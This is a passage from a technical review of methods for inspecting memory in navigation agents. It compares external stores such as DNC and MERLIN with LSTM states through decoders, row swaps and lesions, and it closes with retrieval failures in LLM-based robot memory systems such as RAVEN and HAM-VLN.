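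| Block writes at steps 2–4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reset the controller | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Erase rows 2–4 and reset the controller | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the agent keeps the colour in both places, erasing only the rows or resetting only the controller has no effect. An experimenter who made only one change at a time might conclude that neither place contained the colour. Exchanging the rows would give the agent conflicting information, and its response would depend on which source it relies on more.

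Erasing rows can also give misleading results if the agent treats a missing record as information. For example, the agent might write a distinctive record only when the indicator is blue, and otherwise act as if it were green. Erasing the rows would then have no effect in green runs but a large effect in blue runs, so the experimenter should test both.

If the agent still walks on to the red goal after the experimenter replaces both the whole store and the LSTM state with those from the blue run, the information about the colour must be outside the network, for example in the agent's position in the corridor.

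### How faults in the DNC's lookup affect these tests

The three faults that Csordás and Schmidhuber found in the DNC's memory access can each distort an intervention. A content lookup compares the key with the whole row, so editing the data in a row can stop the agent from finding it. In the earlier example of a tag in a row of 16 entries, doubling the other 15 entries would lower the similarity from 0.25 to 0.13, although the tag is unchanged. The agent may then behave differently because it no longer finds the row, not because it used the edited data. The experimenter can rule this out by holding the read weighting at its original values while changing the content.

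The mask that Csordás and Schmidhuber added to the lookup is also useful for inspection. In one of their tasks, the network stored pairs of items and had to find each pair first by one half and then by the other. The mask changed when the query switched halves. Logging the mask would therefore show which entries served as the address at each step and which ones an experimenter could edit with little effect on the lookup.

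An experimenter can't erase a record in the original DNC by setting its row's usage to zero, because freeing a row doesn't delete its content. Shrinking the row doesn't hide it from content-based lookup either, because cosine similarity ignores length. A row at a tenth of its original size gets the same read weight but contributes only a tenth as much to the read vector. Wiping in the modified DNC hides a row from lookup only because it makes the row so small that the constant in the similarity formula's denominator dominates, which brings the similarity close to zero.

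Old records that remain in the store can also hide the effect of an erasure. If a freed row and a current row match the key equally well, they share the read weight. Erasing the current row shifts most of its weight to the freed one. The agent will then behave normally if the two rows agree, and act on outdated information if they don't.

The blurred temporal links can make an experimenter underestimate how much the agent relies on order. Disabling the links would have had little effect on the network that hardly used them, even if it was using a stored counter to find items in order, as Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect. In a network with sharper links, exchanging only the memory rows could leave the agent following the old order through new content. To exchange a DNC's whole store, the experimenter therefore has to copy the usage values, the link matrix, the record of the last write and the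 previous read weightings along with the rows.

The repairs don't help equally on every task. On 20 question-answering tasks, masking and wiping together cut the mean error from 16.9 to 9.5 per cent, but adding sharper links raised it to 11.0. Csordás and Schmidhuber suggest that these tasks rarely require reading items in the order they were written.

### MERLIN's lesions

Wayne and colleagues removed parts of MERLIN in four experiments, which they call lesions:

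- Without the external memory, the predictor and the policy kept only their separate LSTMs.
- Without the return decoder, the state variable no longer had to predict future reward.
- With only the return decoder, the predictor no longer had to reconstruct observations or match its forecast to the corrected record.
- Without the retroactive update, each row contained only the state variable from its own step.

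Every lesion reduced the final score or slowed learning. MERLIN depended heavily on having the memory and on predicting reward and observations together. Removing the retroactive update did the least harm. It mainly slowed training and modestly lowered the final score.

Wayne and colleagues removed these parts before training, so the results show what MERLIN needs to learn the tasks well, but not which rows a trained agent uses. A network can learn to compensate for a missing component during training, but not if the component is removed afterwards.

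The retroactive update is an example. If an experimenter suddenly emptied the second halves of a trained agent's rows, a row that had matched its key perfectly could fall to a similarity of about 0.71, and the agent might no longer find it. The lesion's mild effect doesn't rule out a severe effect in a trained agent.

The memory lesion takes the store away from the predictor and the policy at the same time, so its effect could come from poorer predictions, the loss of the policy's own reads, or both.

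### From MERLIN's predictor heads to its actions

Wayne and colleagues interpret the specialised read heads, which focused on locations ahead of the agent, doorways and the area around the goal, as evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour. But all three heads belong to the predictor, so the 1,200 numbers they return at step $t$ can influence the policy only through the state variable, which has 200 numbers. These reads help determine the next state variable, $z_{t+1}$, and the predictor's LSTM can carry their content into later ones. A small network then chooses the action from the state variable, the policy's LSTM state and the policy's own read.

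The program also writes $z_{t+1}$ to the store, where the policy can read it from step $t+2$ onwards. A doorway that the predictor read can therefore influence a later action through a row with a different step number.

None of the published analyses changes a read in a trained MERLIN, but the design suggests a way to do it. The experimenter could take two forked runs that differ only in the goal's location and replace the goal head's read at step $t$ in one run with the read from the other. The policy has already chosen its action at step $t$, so that action can't change, and any change at step $t+1$ must have come through $z_{t+1}$. As a check, putting back the original $z_{t+1}$ should restore the original action probabilities exactly. Replacing the policy's own read in the same way would show which read affects the agent's choice more.

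In one variant of MERLIN, the action network directly receives what the predictor reads from memory. This variant scored about as well as the original, so the score alone is weak evidence of how remembered information reaches the action.

### Memory in the environment

Some of what an agent needs to remember may be in traces in its surroundings rather than in the store or the controller. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study agents that can rely on such traces. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. A reader who folds the corner of a page, for example, can later tell from the fold that they stopped there.

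Martin and colleagues prove that an artifact makes part of the agent's history redundant. If a history $H$ contains more than one observation and at least one artifact, there is a sequence $H'$ with one observation fewer that is equally informative about the next observation:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

The test used a grid of 13 by 13 cells, where each agent saw only its own cell and the eight around it. The agents had no store or recurrent state and chose actions from the current view alone. When the shortest path to the goal was visible on the floor, a linear agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, linear agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

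The experimenters had drawn those paths. In a more natural version, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. An agent that left a trail and had 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger agent that left no trail. The agents received no reward for leaving or following the trail, so they had learned to benefit from it by trying to reach the goal.

In these experiments, "memory" means the number of weights an agent needs to learn the task, rather than a record of earlier steps. For the linear agents, fewer weights also meant a smaller view, so the comparison partly measures the effect of how much the agent can see. Fixed landmarks, which record nothing about the agent's behaviour, also helped in some cases, so part of the benefit may come from places being easier to tell apart. As with MERLIN's lesions, Martin and colleagues compared agents trained separately under different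 conditions.

An experimenter could test a trained agent by changing the trail during a run while keeping the network fixed. The experimenter could erase the trail just before a junction or replace it with one that leads the other way. If the agent follows the new trail while its store and LSTM state still contain the old route, its choice at that junction depends on the trail. For agents that leave no visible trace, the experimenter can move the agent to the middle of the corridor to remove any information in its position.

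## Comparing external memories with LSTM states

Most of the tests described so far also work on an LSTM. An experimenter can train a decoder on its state, exchange the state between two runs or reset it. To find out whether an external memory is easier to interpret, the experimenter needs two agents that differ in their memory and in as little else as possible. Five things should be the same for both:

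- The task. Both agents should face the same mazes and receive the same inputs. An agent that gets its coordinates from the simulator has a head start in any test of what it knows about places.
- Performance. An agent that never learned to return to the goal may not store the goal's location at all, and a decoder can't recover what isn't there. The experimenter can save copies of each agent during training and compare two that score equally well.
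- The training objective. An agent that learns to reconstruct its view will probably store more about the scene than one that learns only from reward.
- The decoder. Both memories should get the same type of decoder, the same number of examples and the same amount of tuning.
- The size of the decoder's input. If one memory supplies 2,000 numbers and the other 500, the experimenter can multiply each by a random matrix that brings both down to the same length.

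Even two equally good agents take different routes and see different things. Moving both along the same recorded path removes that difference, but it puts at least one of them on a route it might not have chosen.

The training objective often changes together with the memory, so its effect should be tested separately. An experimenter can do this by training four agents, with or without a store and with or without learning to predict observations. Let $Y_{sp}$ be an agent's result, where $s$ is 1 if it has a store and $p$ is 1 if it learns to predict, and each is 0 otherwise. The store's effect is $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ without prediction and $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ with it. If the two differ, the store's effect depends on the objective.

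### MERLIN and its comparison agents

Wayne and colleagues trained agents for all four combinations, although they did not present them as a crossed design. The table shows their reported results for the large mazes, with visits to the goal counted over 90 seconds.

| | Reward and return prediction only | Also reconstructs and predicts observations |
|---|---|---|
| No store | RL-LSTM: 11 visits; goal decoded less accurately than from MERLIN | MERLIN without its memory: learning curves only, no goal decoding |
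| Store | RL-MEM: 11 visits; goal decoded less accurately than from MERLIN | MERLIN: 24 visits; average decoding error of 1.67 units |

To decode the goal's location, Wayne and colleagues divided the maze into 15 by 15 cells and trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a probability $p(x, y)$ to each cell. If the goal is at $(x^*, y^*)$, the error is

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\big(|x - x^*| + |y - y^*|\big),$$

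the average number of cells between guess and goal, counted along the grid. For MERLIN this came to 1.67, or less than one cell in each direction, and it fell as the agent made more trips to the goal. If goals were spread evenly over the grid, a decoder that always named the central cell would have an error of about 7.5. MERLIN's lead also held when the decoder had to give the goal's direction and distance from the agent, with 16 directions and 22 distances to choose from. The text gives no error figures for the other two agents.

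The most obvious reading is that the store made the goal's location easier to decode, but RL-MEM counts against it. RL-MEM had a store too, and it did no better than the plain LSTM agent on any of the four navigation tasks:

| Visits to the goal in 90 seconds | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mazes | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
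| Large mazes | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

The external memory had no effect on visits without prediction, but MERLIN, which learns to predict, did much worse when Wayne and colleagues removed its memory. The memory and the predictive objective evidently worked together. Prediction doesn't guarantee success either, since UNREAL, an earlier agent that learns auxiliary predictions, scored below MERLIN and both comparison agents.

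RL-MEM performed poorly partly because its training windows were short. When Wayne and colleagues lengthened the windows for the two comparison agents, both improved on the navigation tasks but still scored below MERLIN.

The decoding results also compare agents that did not perform equally well. Of the three agents, only MERLIN returned to the goal faster on later visits within a run. The other two showed no sign of remembering where the goal was, so their decoders may have failed because its location was missing rather than hard to read. An early copy of MERLIN that averaged 11 visits would make a fairer comparison.

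The decoders also received inputs of different sizes. MERLIN's received 1,912 numbers: 200 from the state variable, 512 from the predictor's LSTM and 1,200 from its three reads. RL-MEM's received 1,112 and RL-LSTM's only 512. The LSTM inputs were always hidden vectors. An LSTM holds its longer-lasting memory in its cell vector, and the output gate can keep some of this information out of the hidden vector, so RL-LSTM may have stored more than could be decoded from its hidden vector.

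Since MERLIN's decoder received the LSTM state along with the reads, the 1.67 units can't be attributed to the external memory. Separate decoders for the state variable, the LSTM state and the reads would show which of these inputs carried the goal's location. The decoder for MERLIN's LSTM state would be especially useful because it would have 512 inputs, the same number as RL-LSTM's.

### Separating memory from other effects on the score

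Adding a memory can change an agent's score for reasons unrelated to remembering. For example, the network has more parameters and may be harder to train. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate these effects using pairs of games. The two versions of each game have the same rules, controls and image size, but one shows everything the agent needs on screen and the other hides some of it.

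Let $J$ be the average score, with a superscript for whether the agent has a memory and a subscript for whether the game is fully or partly visible. Wang and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{Gap} = J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{full}} - J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{part}}, \qquad \text{Bias} = J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{full}} - J^{\text{none}}_{\text{full}}.$$

The Gap, which they call the Observability Gap, is what the agent loses by having to work out the hidden information. The Memory Bias is the effect of adding a memory where none is needed. Rearranging gives

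$$J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{part}} = J^{\text{none}}_{\text{full}} + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap},$$

so two memories can reach the same score in different ways. Two of the seven networks that Wang and colleagues tested, Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU, scored 0.469 and 0.471 on the partly visible games. Gated DeltaNet's Gap was 0.090 smaller, but its Bias was 0.091 worse. It was better at recovering hidden information, and it paid for this with some other handicap, perhaps harder training.

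The tests included a GRU and a transformer, but not a plain LSTM or an external memory. The method would suit MERLIN's mazes well. If the mazes always showed the way to the goal, any advantage MERLIN still had over RL-LSTM would have to come from something other than remembering the goal, such as better vision.

### Maps in a plain LSTM

The strongest evidence that an LSTM state can be interpreted comes from agents that can't see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in 3D replicas of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting point. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move and finding that its position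 has not changed as expected.

The agent's memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Its hidden and cell vectors together contain 3,072 numbers, with no spatial layout. In training, the agent was rewarded only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. It succeeded in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses it had never visited. Its route efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent, where a failed trip scores 0 and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded about as often but averaged 83.0 per cent for route efficiency.

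Wijmans and colleagues first checked that the agent used its memory. They rebuilt the LSTM state from only the last $k$ steps and let the agent act on it. With $k = 1$ the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until $k$ reached about a thousand, by which time it had typically walked 89 metres. They acknowledge that this test is unnatural, since the agent might not have taken those steps had it really started there. When they instead trained agents with a fixed memory limit, even the longest limit they could train, 256 steps, did not match unlimited memory.

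#### Collisions and floor plans

A linear decoder detected with 98 per cent accuracy, from the LSTM state, whether the last move had ended in a collision. Using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers, it reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, although a decoder that always gave the more frequent answer might do better. Even so, the result shows that an LSTM trained by reward can store a fact in a few entries rather than hundreds.

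An agent needs only a short memory to detect a collision, because it can compare its last two positions, but building up a floor plan takes much longer. Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger, convolutional decoder to draw a floor plan of where the agent could walk, using the LSTM state at the end of an episode. They scored only locations within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The average overlap between the decoded and true plans (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for an agent with random weights that they moved along the same paths.

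The 20-point difference must come from training, because both agents had the same architecture and followed the same routes. The plans come partly from the decoder, which has learned what houses look like. When the agent had followed one wall, for instance, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues note that such predictions need knowledge of buildings as well as the agent's memory. A decoder given the recorded path would show how good a plan the agent's experience allows, and so how much of that experience the LSTM had kept.

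For agents with a depth camera, the results were mixed. The overlap was 40.1 per cent for the trained agent and 42.9 per cent for the untrained one, but the trained agent had higher accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells, at 61.8 per cent against 53.1 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when they have no easier way to solve the task. An agent that can see the next doorway has less need to remember where the walls are. This is a good reason not to generalise from the blind agents to MERLIN or Neural Map, which both navigate by sight.

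#### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether another agent could use the memory. After the first agent reached its goal, they copied its final LSTM state into a second blind agent, which then had to make the same trip. The second agent scored 85.0 on the path measure, against 62.9 for the first.

That 22-point gain overstates the value of the memory because second trips took place only if the first agent had succeeded. Excluding the first agent's failures would raise its average to about 66. The better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained agent. Agents given the transplanted memory beat both by 13 points on the path measure and by 4 points in success rate.

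The transplanted memory was equally useful for the trip back from the goal to the start, so the second agent was not replaying a sequence of actions. The second agent left out many of the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across floor the first agent had never visited. When Wijmans and colleagues switched off the position input in one version, a second agent could often complete trips of up to five metres using only the transplanted memory.

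However, the second agent had trained with transplanted memories, so it had learned how to use them. The experiment therefore shows that the LSTM state contained useful information about the house and that a network of the same design could learn to extract it. It doesn't show that the first agent used that information when choosing its actions. In that respect, a transplant is more like training a decoder on the LSTM state than like exchanging rows between two runs of one agent.

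#### Forgotten detours

A decoder could also recover the agent's past positions from the LSTM state. Its average error for the position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it was given the state from an unrelated episode.

The decoder did worse on detours, where the agent had walked roughly in a loop. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62 per cent of them. The average detour lasted about 100 steps. They conclude that the agent forgets these loops and keeps what matters for reaching its goal.

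An append-only store could not give this result in the same form. The program writes a row at every step of a detour, whether or not the detour matters, so the presence of those rows is not evidence that they are useful to the agent. In an LSTM, training determines what the state retains, so what is missing from it can be informative. With a store, the experimenter would have to check whether the agent ignores the detour rows when it reads.

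Wijmans and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on agents that can read and write a map that isn't directly supervised. This would come close to the fair comparison described above, particularly if the LSTM and the map received the same position input and were analyzed with the same decoders.

### Recurrent states with a spatial layout

An LSTM's state can have addresses, as an external memory does. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained agents to play this game with a recurrent state that is also a grid. Each layer is a convolutional LSTM, which applies the usual gates but keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board. The agent updates the whole state several times before each move.

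In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders on such an agent, using only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a single square. The decoders had to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. They did far better than decoders that received the board instead. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped, so the agent stored its plans for a square mostly at that square.

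An earlier study of these agents, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), also found a decoder whose directions could change the agent's actions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that most of the plan could be read without a decoder. The agent has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 20 of them, a high value meant that the agent would push a box on that square in a particular direction, such as up or left, depending on the channel. Ten channels represented the agent's own movements in the same way, 29 combined several directions, and only 21 could not be interpreted.

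To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped selected channels from carrying information between steps, while still letting the network recompute them from the current view. Doing this to the 59 channels that held paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differed in size, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3 points.

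Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for edits along a decoder's directions. For the agent's own movements, channel edits worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and decoder edits in 20.7 per cent. They explain that those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. The main analysis covers a single trained network, but they found the same kinds of channel in four others.

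Sokoban shows the whole board at all times, so these states contain plans rather than records of places out of view. They are still relevant to the comparison because they show that a recurrent state can be about as readable as researchers hoped an external memory would be. Much of this readability comes from the layout, which gives each number a square, just as Neural Map gives each vector a cell. An inspector can then easily see that a row of high values leads from a box to a target. A crossed experiment should therefore treat layout as a third factor, separate from whether the memory is external.

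### Tracing an LSTM cell back to past steps

Tracing what a read returns back to the steps that wrote it looks like a special advantage of external memories. An LSTM's cell vector can be split up in much the same way. Applying the cell equation from the first section repeatedly, starting from $s_0 = 0$, gives

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{j=k+1}^{t} f_j \Big) \odot i_k \odot u_k.$$

Each term is what entered the cell at step $k$, multiplied by every forget gate since then. The derivation is exact, and the result has the same form as the formula for a DNC row, with the forget gate in place of the fraction that survives an erasure.

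In the indicator maze, one entry of the cell might gain 0.72 when the agent passes the green tile at step 3 and 0.20 in a dead end at step 41. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the first contribution shrinks to 0.41 by step 60 and the second to 0.17. An experimenter who has logged the gates and candidates can calculate these contributions for every entry and step.

In the same calculation, every forget gate after step 41 multiplies both contributions by the same number, so their ratio stays at about 5 to 2 for the rest of the run, whatever the agent sees. The network can shrink the whole entry or favour a different one, but it can't strengthen the tile relative to the dead end. If the two are in separate rows of an external store, a read at step 60 can put 90 per cent of its weight on the tile, and a read at step 61 can put 90 per cent on the dead end. Unlike an LSTM gate, a single read weighting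 therefore shows which past steps the agent selected at that moment.

The store's log is also much shorter. By the end of a 1,350-step run, each MERLIN read head has 1,350 weights to plot. An LSTM with two layers of 256 units has 512 cell entries, and each entry has a contribution from every step, for a total of 691,200 numbers. Each entry is the sum of its contributions, but it passes through a tanh and the output gate before it reaches the rest of the network, so the contributions to the hidden vector don't simply add up. As with stored rows, what enters the cell at step 41 may contain information from step 3, because the LSTM computes its candidate from the previous hidden vector.

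#### Measuring the influence of past observations

Gradients offer a measure of time that works for both kinds of memory. Wang and colleagues calculate how much a small change to the image $o_t$ would alter the agent's estimates $Q$ of future reward at a later step $n$, and divide by the total over all steps:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \|\nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a)\|_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \|\nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a)\|_1}.$$

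The recall density is this quantity averaged over many episodes, after rescaling them to the same length. In the indicator maze, the recall density of an agent that remembers the colour should peak at the steps when the indicator was in view.

The fully visible games provide a check on the measure. Only the latest image matters in these games, so all of the influence should fall at the very end of the episode. Yet in every game, images from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial influence, even though the networks had a direct connection that let them bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". It also made the agents fragile, because noise in a single past image could change the preferred action many steps later.

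Decoding old information from a recurrent state therefore doesn't show that the agent needs it, even if the agent responds to it. The same check would work for an external memory. If the indicator's colour stayed on screen throughout, an agent with an external memory would not need to read its old record of the colour, and any remaining attention to that row would be a habit that the task doesn't require.

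Gradients can also miss a memory that matters. If the colour pushes a cell entry to 3, the tanh turns it into 0.995, where the slope is only about 0.01. A small change to the original image would barely affect the output, even though replacing green with blue might reverse the agent's choice. For a fact that an LSTM stores as a large cell value, swapping the state between runs is the safer test.

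### Reading units and shrinking the cell

Looking at single units is the simplest way to inspect a recurrent state, and it can work. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the state as a heat map, with one row per unit and one column per step, next to the agent's view, route and actions. The agent had a GRU with 128 units and had to collect four items in a fixed order in Doom: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Three experts used the tool, including one who had designed the agent and helped develop DRLViz.

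All three experts concluded that the agent tracked which items it had collected and did not store the positions of items it had seen. They found several units that behaved like flags, switching on at some event and staying on. One also saw the agent walk into the same dead end twice and inferred that it had no record of the dead end.

One of those flags shows how easily such labels go wrong. An expert saw a unit change when the green armour came into view and labelled it "has seen the green armour". But that episode had begun with the red armour in view, and the unit was inactive at the start of another episode that began with no armour in view. He inferred that the unit responded to either armour and changed the label to "has seen an armour". He had to revise the label again when he noticed that the unit kept its value after the agent had collected the green armour, although the red one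 was still in view. Another unit, thought to indicate that the agent had collected the health pack, became active four steps before the agent collected it. Jaunet and colleagues treat the experts' findings as hypotheses for later testing, which seems right, since none of them involved changing a unit to see what the agent would do.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did change the memory, though only slightly. They shrank an LSTM's entire cell vector by 1 per cent and measured the effect on the action scores $\pi_u$, the numbers that the network turns into action probabilities:

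$$S_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(s) - \pi_u(0.99\,s)\big\|^2.$$

In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. In Space Invaders there was no clear pattern. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary and point out that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance when it has to hit the ball. Shrinking the current image's vector encoding by 1 per cent would test this. If the effect of that change also peaked just before the hit, the peak would reflect the difficulty of the moment and not the importance of memory.

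The method shrinks the whole cell at once, so it can show when the cell matters but not which of its contents matter. The decomposition by past step suggests a more precise version, in which an experimenter could subtract only what entered the cell at steps 2 to 4. This is the nearest equivalent in an LSTM to erasing a row of an external memory.

### Where, when, what and whether used

Spatial information is easier to read from a map-shaped memory than from an ordinary LSTM, but the Sokoban agents show that a recurrent state with the same layout has the same advantage. The blind agents' past positions could be decoded from their LSTM state. Even though these agents received their current position as an input, this is better evidence of what an agent knows about its route than positions the experimenter matches to memory rows using a movement log.

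The clearest advantage of external memories over LSTM states is that read weightings, which LSTMs lack, show which past steps the agent selected. This holds at least if writing is append-only and the agent doesn't copy old information into new rows.

There is no good evidence that the contents of an external memory are easier to decode than an LSTM state, and MERLIN's results suggest that the training objective matters at least as much as the external memory. A small additional experiment, training the same goal decoder on the version of MERLIN without a memory, would show whether prediction alone makes the goal's location decodable from an LSTM state.

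An external memory makes it easier in one respect to test whether the agent uses a record, because the experimenter can swap a single row and leave the others unchanged. The equivalent edit in an LSTM requires someone to have already identified a decoder's direction, a decomposition or a set of channels. But agents with an external memory usually have an LSTM to search as well. A plain LSTM agent has only one memory, so it can be easier to rule out possibilities there, even if each finding takes more work.

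## Inspecting agents that store text, images and maps

Many navigation agents of 2025 and 2026 store sentences, photographs or labelled maps, which a person can read without a decoder. Their actions come from a language model or a vision-language model, a large network that takes in text and images and produces text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes one step of such an agent as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

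Here $x_t$ is the new input, $M_t$ the store and $g_t$ the current goal. $R$ retrieves entries, $\pi_\theta$ is the model that picks the action $a_t$, and $U$ updates the store using feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$ from the environment.

An experimenter can log the store and the retrieved entries word for word. $R$ often returns a short list, and an entry that isn't on it can't affect the action through that read, whereas soft attention gives every row some weight. If the right entry is missing from the list, retrieval has failed. If the entry is on the list but the model ignores or misreads it, the failure is one of use. That failure happens inside $\pi_\theta$, so being able to read the store doesn't help explain it.

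### A store of images on a walking robot

*RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-legged robot a memory made of camera images. While the robot explores a building, a program saves each frame with the robot's position, the time and an embedding (a vector that an image network computes from the frame). The model does not control what the program saves.

When a user later asks a question, a vision-language model can search the store by text, time, place or example image. A text search compares the embedding of the model's query with those of the stored frames. In the robot tests, the strongest models received five frames per search, each with its position, time and similarity score, and could search up to three times. The model then outputs a position, and an ordinary path planner takes the robot there.

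In one published trace, the user says that Adam is back from sports training and asks where his clothes are. The model first searches for Adam's clothes near closets, laundry baskets and beds. The results include a hanging jacket, but the model classifies the evidence as insufficient and searches again for jackets, shirts and coat racks. It then selects a black garment on a coat stand, in frames from 19:04:00 and 19:04:02, and answers with the position (1.71, −4.13). That is where the robot stood when it took the picture, so RAVEN, like Neural Map, stores an object under the observer's location.

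The log contains every query, every returned frame and the model's written reasons. But the reasons are also output from the model and don't prove what produced the answer. To check them, an experimenter could delete the coat-stand frames and ask again. If the model still gave the same position, the position must have come from somewhere other than those frames.

### Notes that the planner writes itself

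In *HAM-VLN* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot follows written instructions through an unfamiliar building. At each stop, or waypoint, a vision-language model chooses where to go next and, in the same response, writes down the type of room, the objects in view and its progress through the instructions. If the model decides to turn back, the program also attaches the model's reason to the places the robot is abandoning. These notes go into a graph that links places to each other and to the objects found there.

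Some of these entries are inferences from observations. For example, a place has the label "office" because the model classified it as one, so an inspector needs the original images to check the label.

To retrieve entries, the program scores each place $p$ against the current part of the instruction, $q_t$:

$$s_t(p) = \mathrm{rel}(q_t, p) + 0.3 \times 0.85^{\,t - \tau(p)} + 0.3\,\mathrm{sal}(p).$$

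The first term is the similarity between the instruction and the place's summary. The second decreases as the number of waypoints since the last visit, $\tau(p)$, grows. The third is higher for places with matching landmarks and many objects. The program takes the three best places, adds their neighbours and the current place's neighbours, and keeps at most five.

Suppose the robot needs a hallway it left ten waypoints ago. The hallway has a relevance of 0.60 and a salience of 0.5, for a total score of 0.81. A kitchen it left one waypoint ago has the same salience and a relevance of 0.45, but it scores 0.86 because the visit was more recent. If several such places compete, the hallway may drop off the list. Logging relevance, salience and recency separately would show why.

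A note about a dead end does not affect the score of its place, and the model receives the note only if the program retrieves that place. The store can therefore contain a warning that the model never receives. Besides the retrieved places, the model gets the current view, images from the latest completed waypoint and a record of its progress, any of which might contain the same information.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of this memory and ran each version three times on 100 test episodes. Route efficiency is the measure used for the blind agents.

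| Version | Success | Route efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Without failure notes | 55.7% | 36.9% |
| Without the record of when it visited places | 53.3% | 41.6% |
| Without the content of places and objects | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| Graph alone, without these three | 50.7% | 31.5% |
| All past images instead of the graph | 53.3% | 38.1% |

Liu and colleagues did not train the model on the task, so these removals are closer to interventions on a finished agent than MERLIN's lesions were. They still don't show that the model acts on the content of a particular note.

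In the published example, the model mistakenly tried to stop in a kitchen, then wrote that it would return to the office and look for a hallway with an eye chart on the left wall. It later retrieved this note at an intersection, took the right hallway and reached the goal. If the instruction also mentioned the eye chart, as seems likely, the model could have made the same choice without the note.

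### Failures of writing, retrieval and use

Hu and colleagues compared RAVEN with *ReMEmbR* (2024), a system that captions what the robot sees and searches the captions. Both systems used the same vision-language model to answer 21 questions about real buildings. RAVEN succeeded in 92.4 per cent of trials and ReMEmbR in 76.7 per cent.

One question was about a smart-home controller box, which was near position (6.03, −1.64). ReMEmbR's model searched for a smart-home controller box, then for home automation equipment, then for a control unit, but none of the searches returned the right frame. The model wrote that it had not seen such a box and chose a "black device that could be a computer" at (2.45, 0.08), about 4 metres from the correct position.

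The searches had nothing to match because the caption for the right frame described only generic objects and didn't mention the controller. The information was lost when the captioner wrote the entry, though the search log alone makes this look like a retrieval failure. The experimenter can discover the loss only by comparing the captions with the original images, and should therefore save the images even if the agent doesn't use them. RAVEN, which searches the images directly, found the box.

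In a true retrieval failure, the store contains the answer but the search doesn't return it. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example from outside navigation. A store recorded that a woman writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer memory, that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and answered "maybe". A navigation store could fail similarly if it filled up with near-identical captions of one corridor, because they might take up all of the few results a search returns. *ReMEmbR* warns that repetitive entries dilute the useful ones.

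The captions can also be wrong. In a test on house-tour videos, the caption for a frame showing the outside of a house included an inference, based on the stone chimney, that there was a fireplace inside. When asked to find a fireplace, the agent chose that frame, although another caption described the real fireplace in a living room. Hu and colleagues could not explain the choice. The list of returned captions would show whether the model received both captions or only the misleading one.

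Hu and colleagues also tested a model that received all the frames at once, with no retrieval. It wrongly located a safety helmet on a blue chair in a sports area, when the helmet was on grey seating elsewhere. Retrieval could not have caused this error, so the model must have misread the images or their positions.

| Failure | Example | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never written | Controller box missing from the caption | Original image next to the caption |
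| Entry stored but not retrieved | Hometown condition for the postcards | Full store at that moment, query, returned list and scores |
| False entry followed | Fireplace inferred from a chimney | Original image, caption and returned list |
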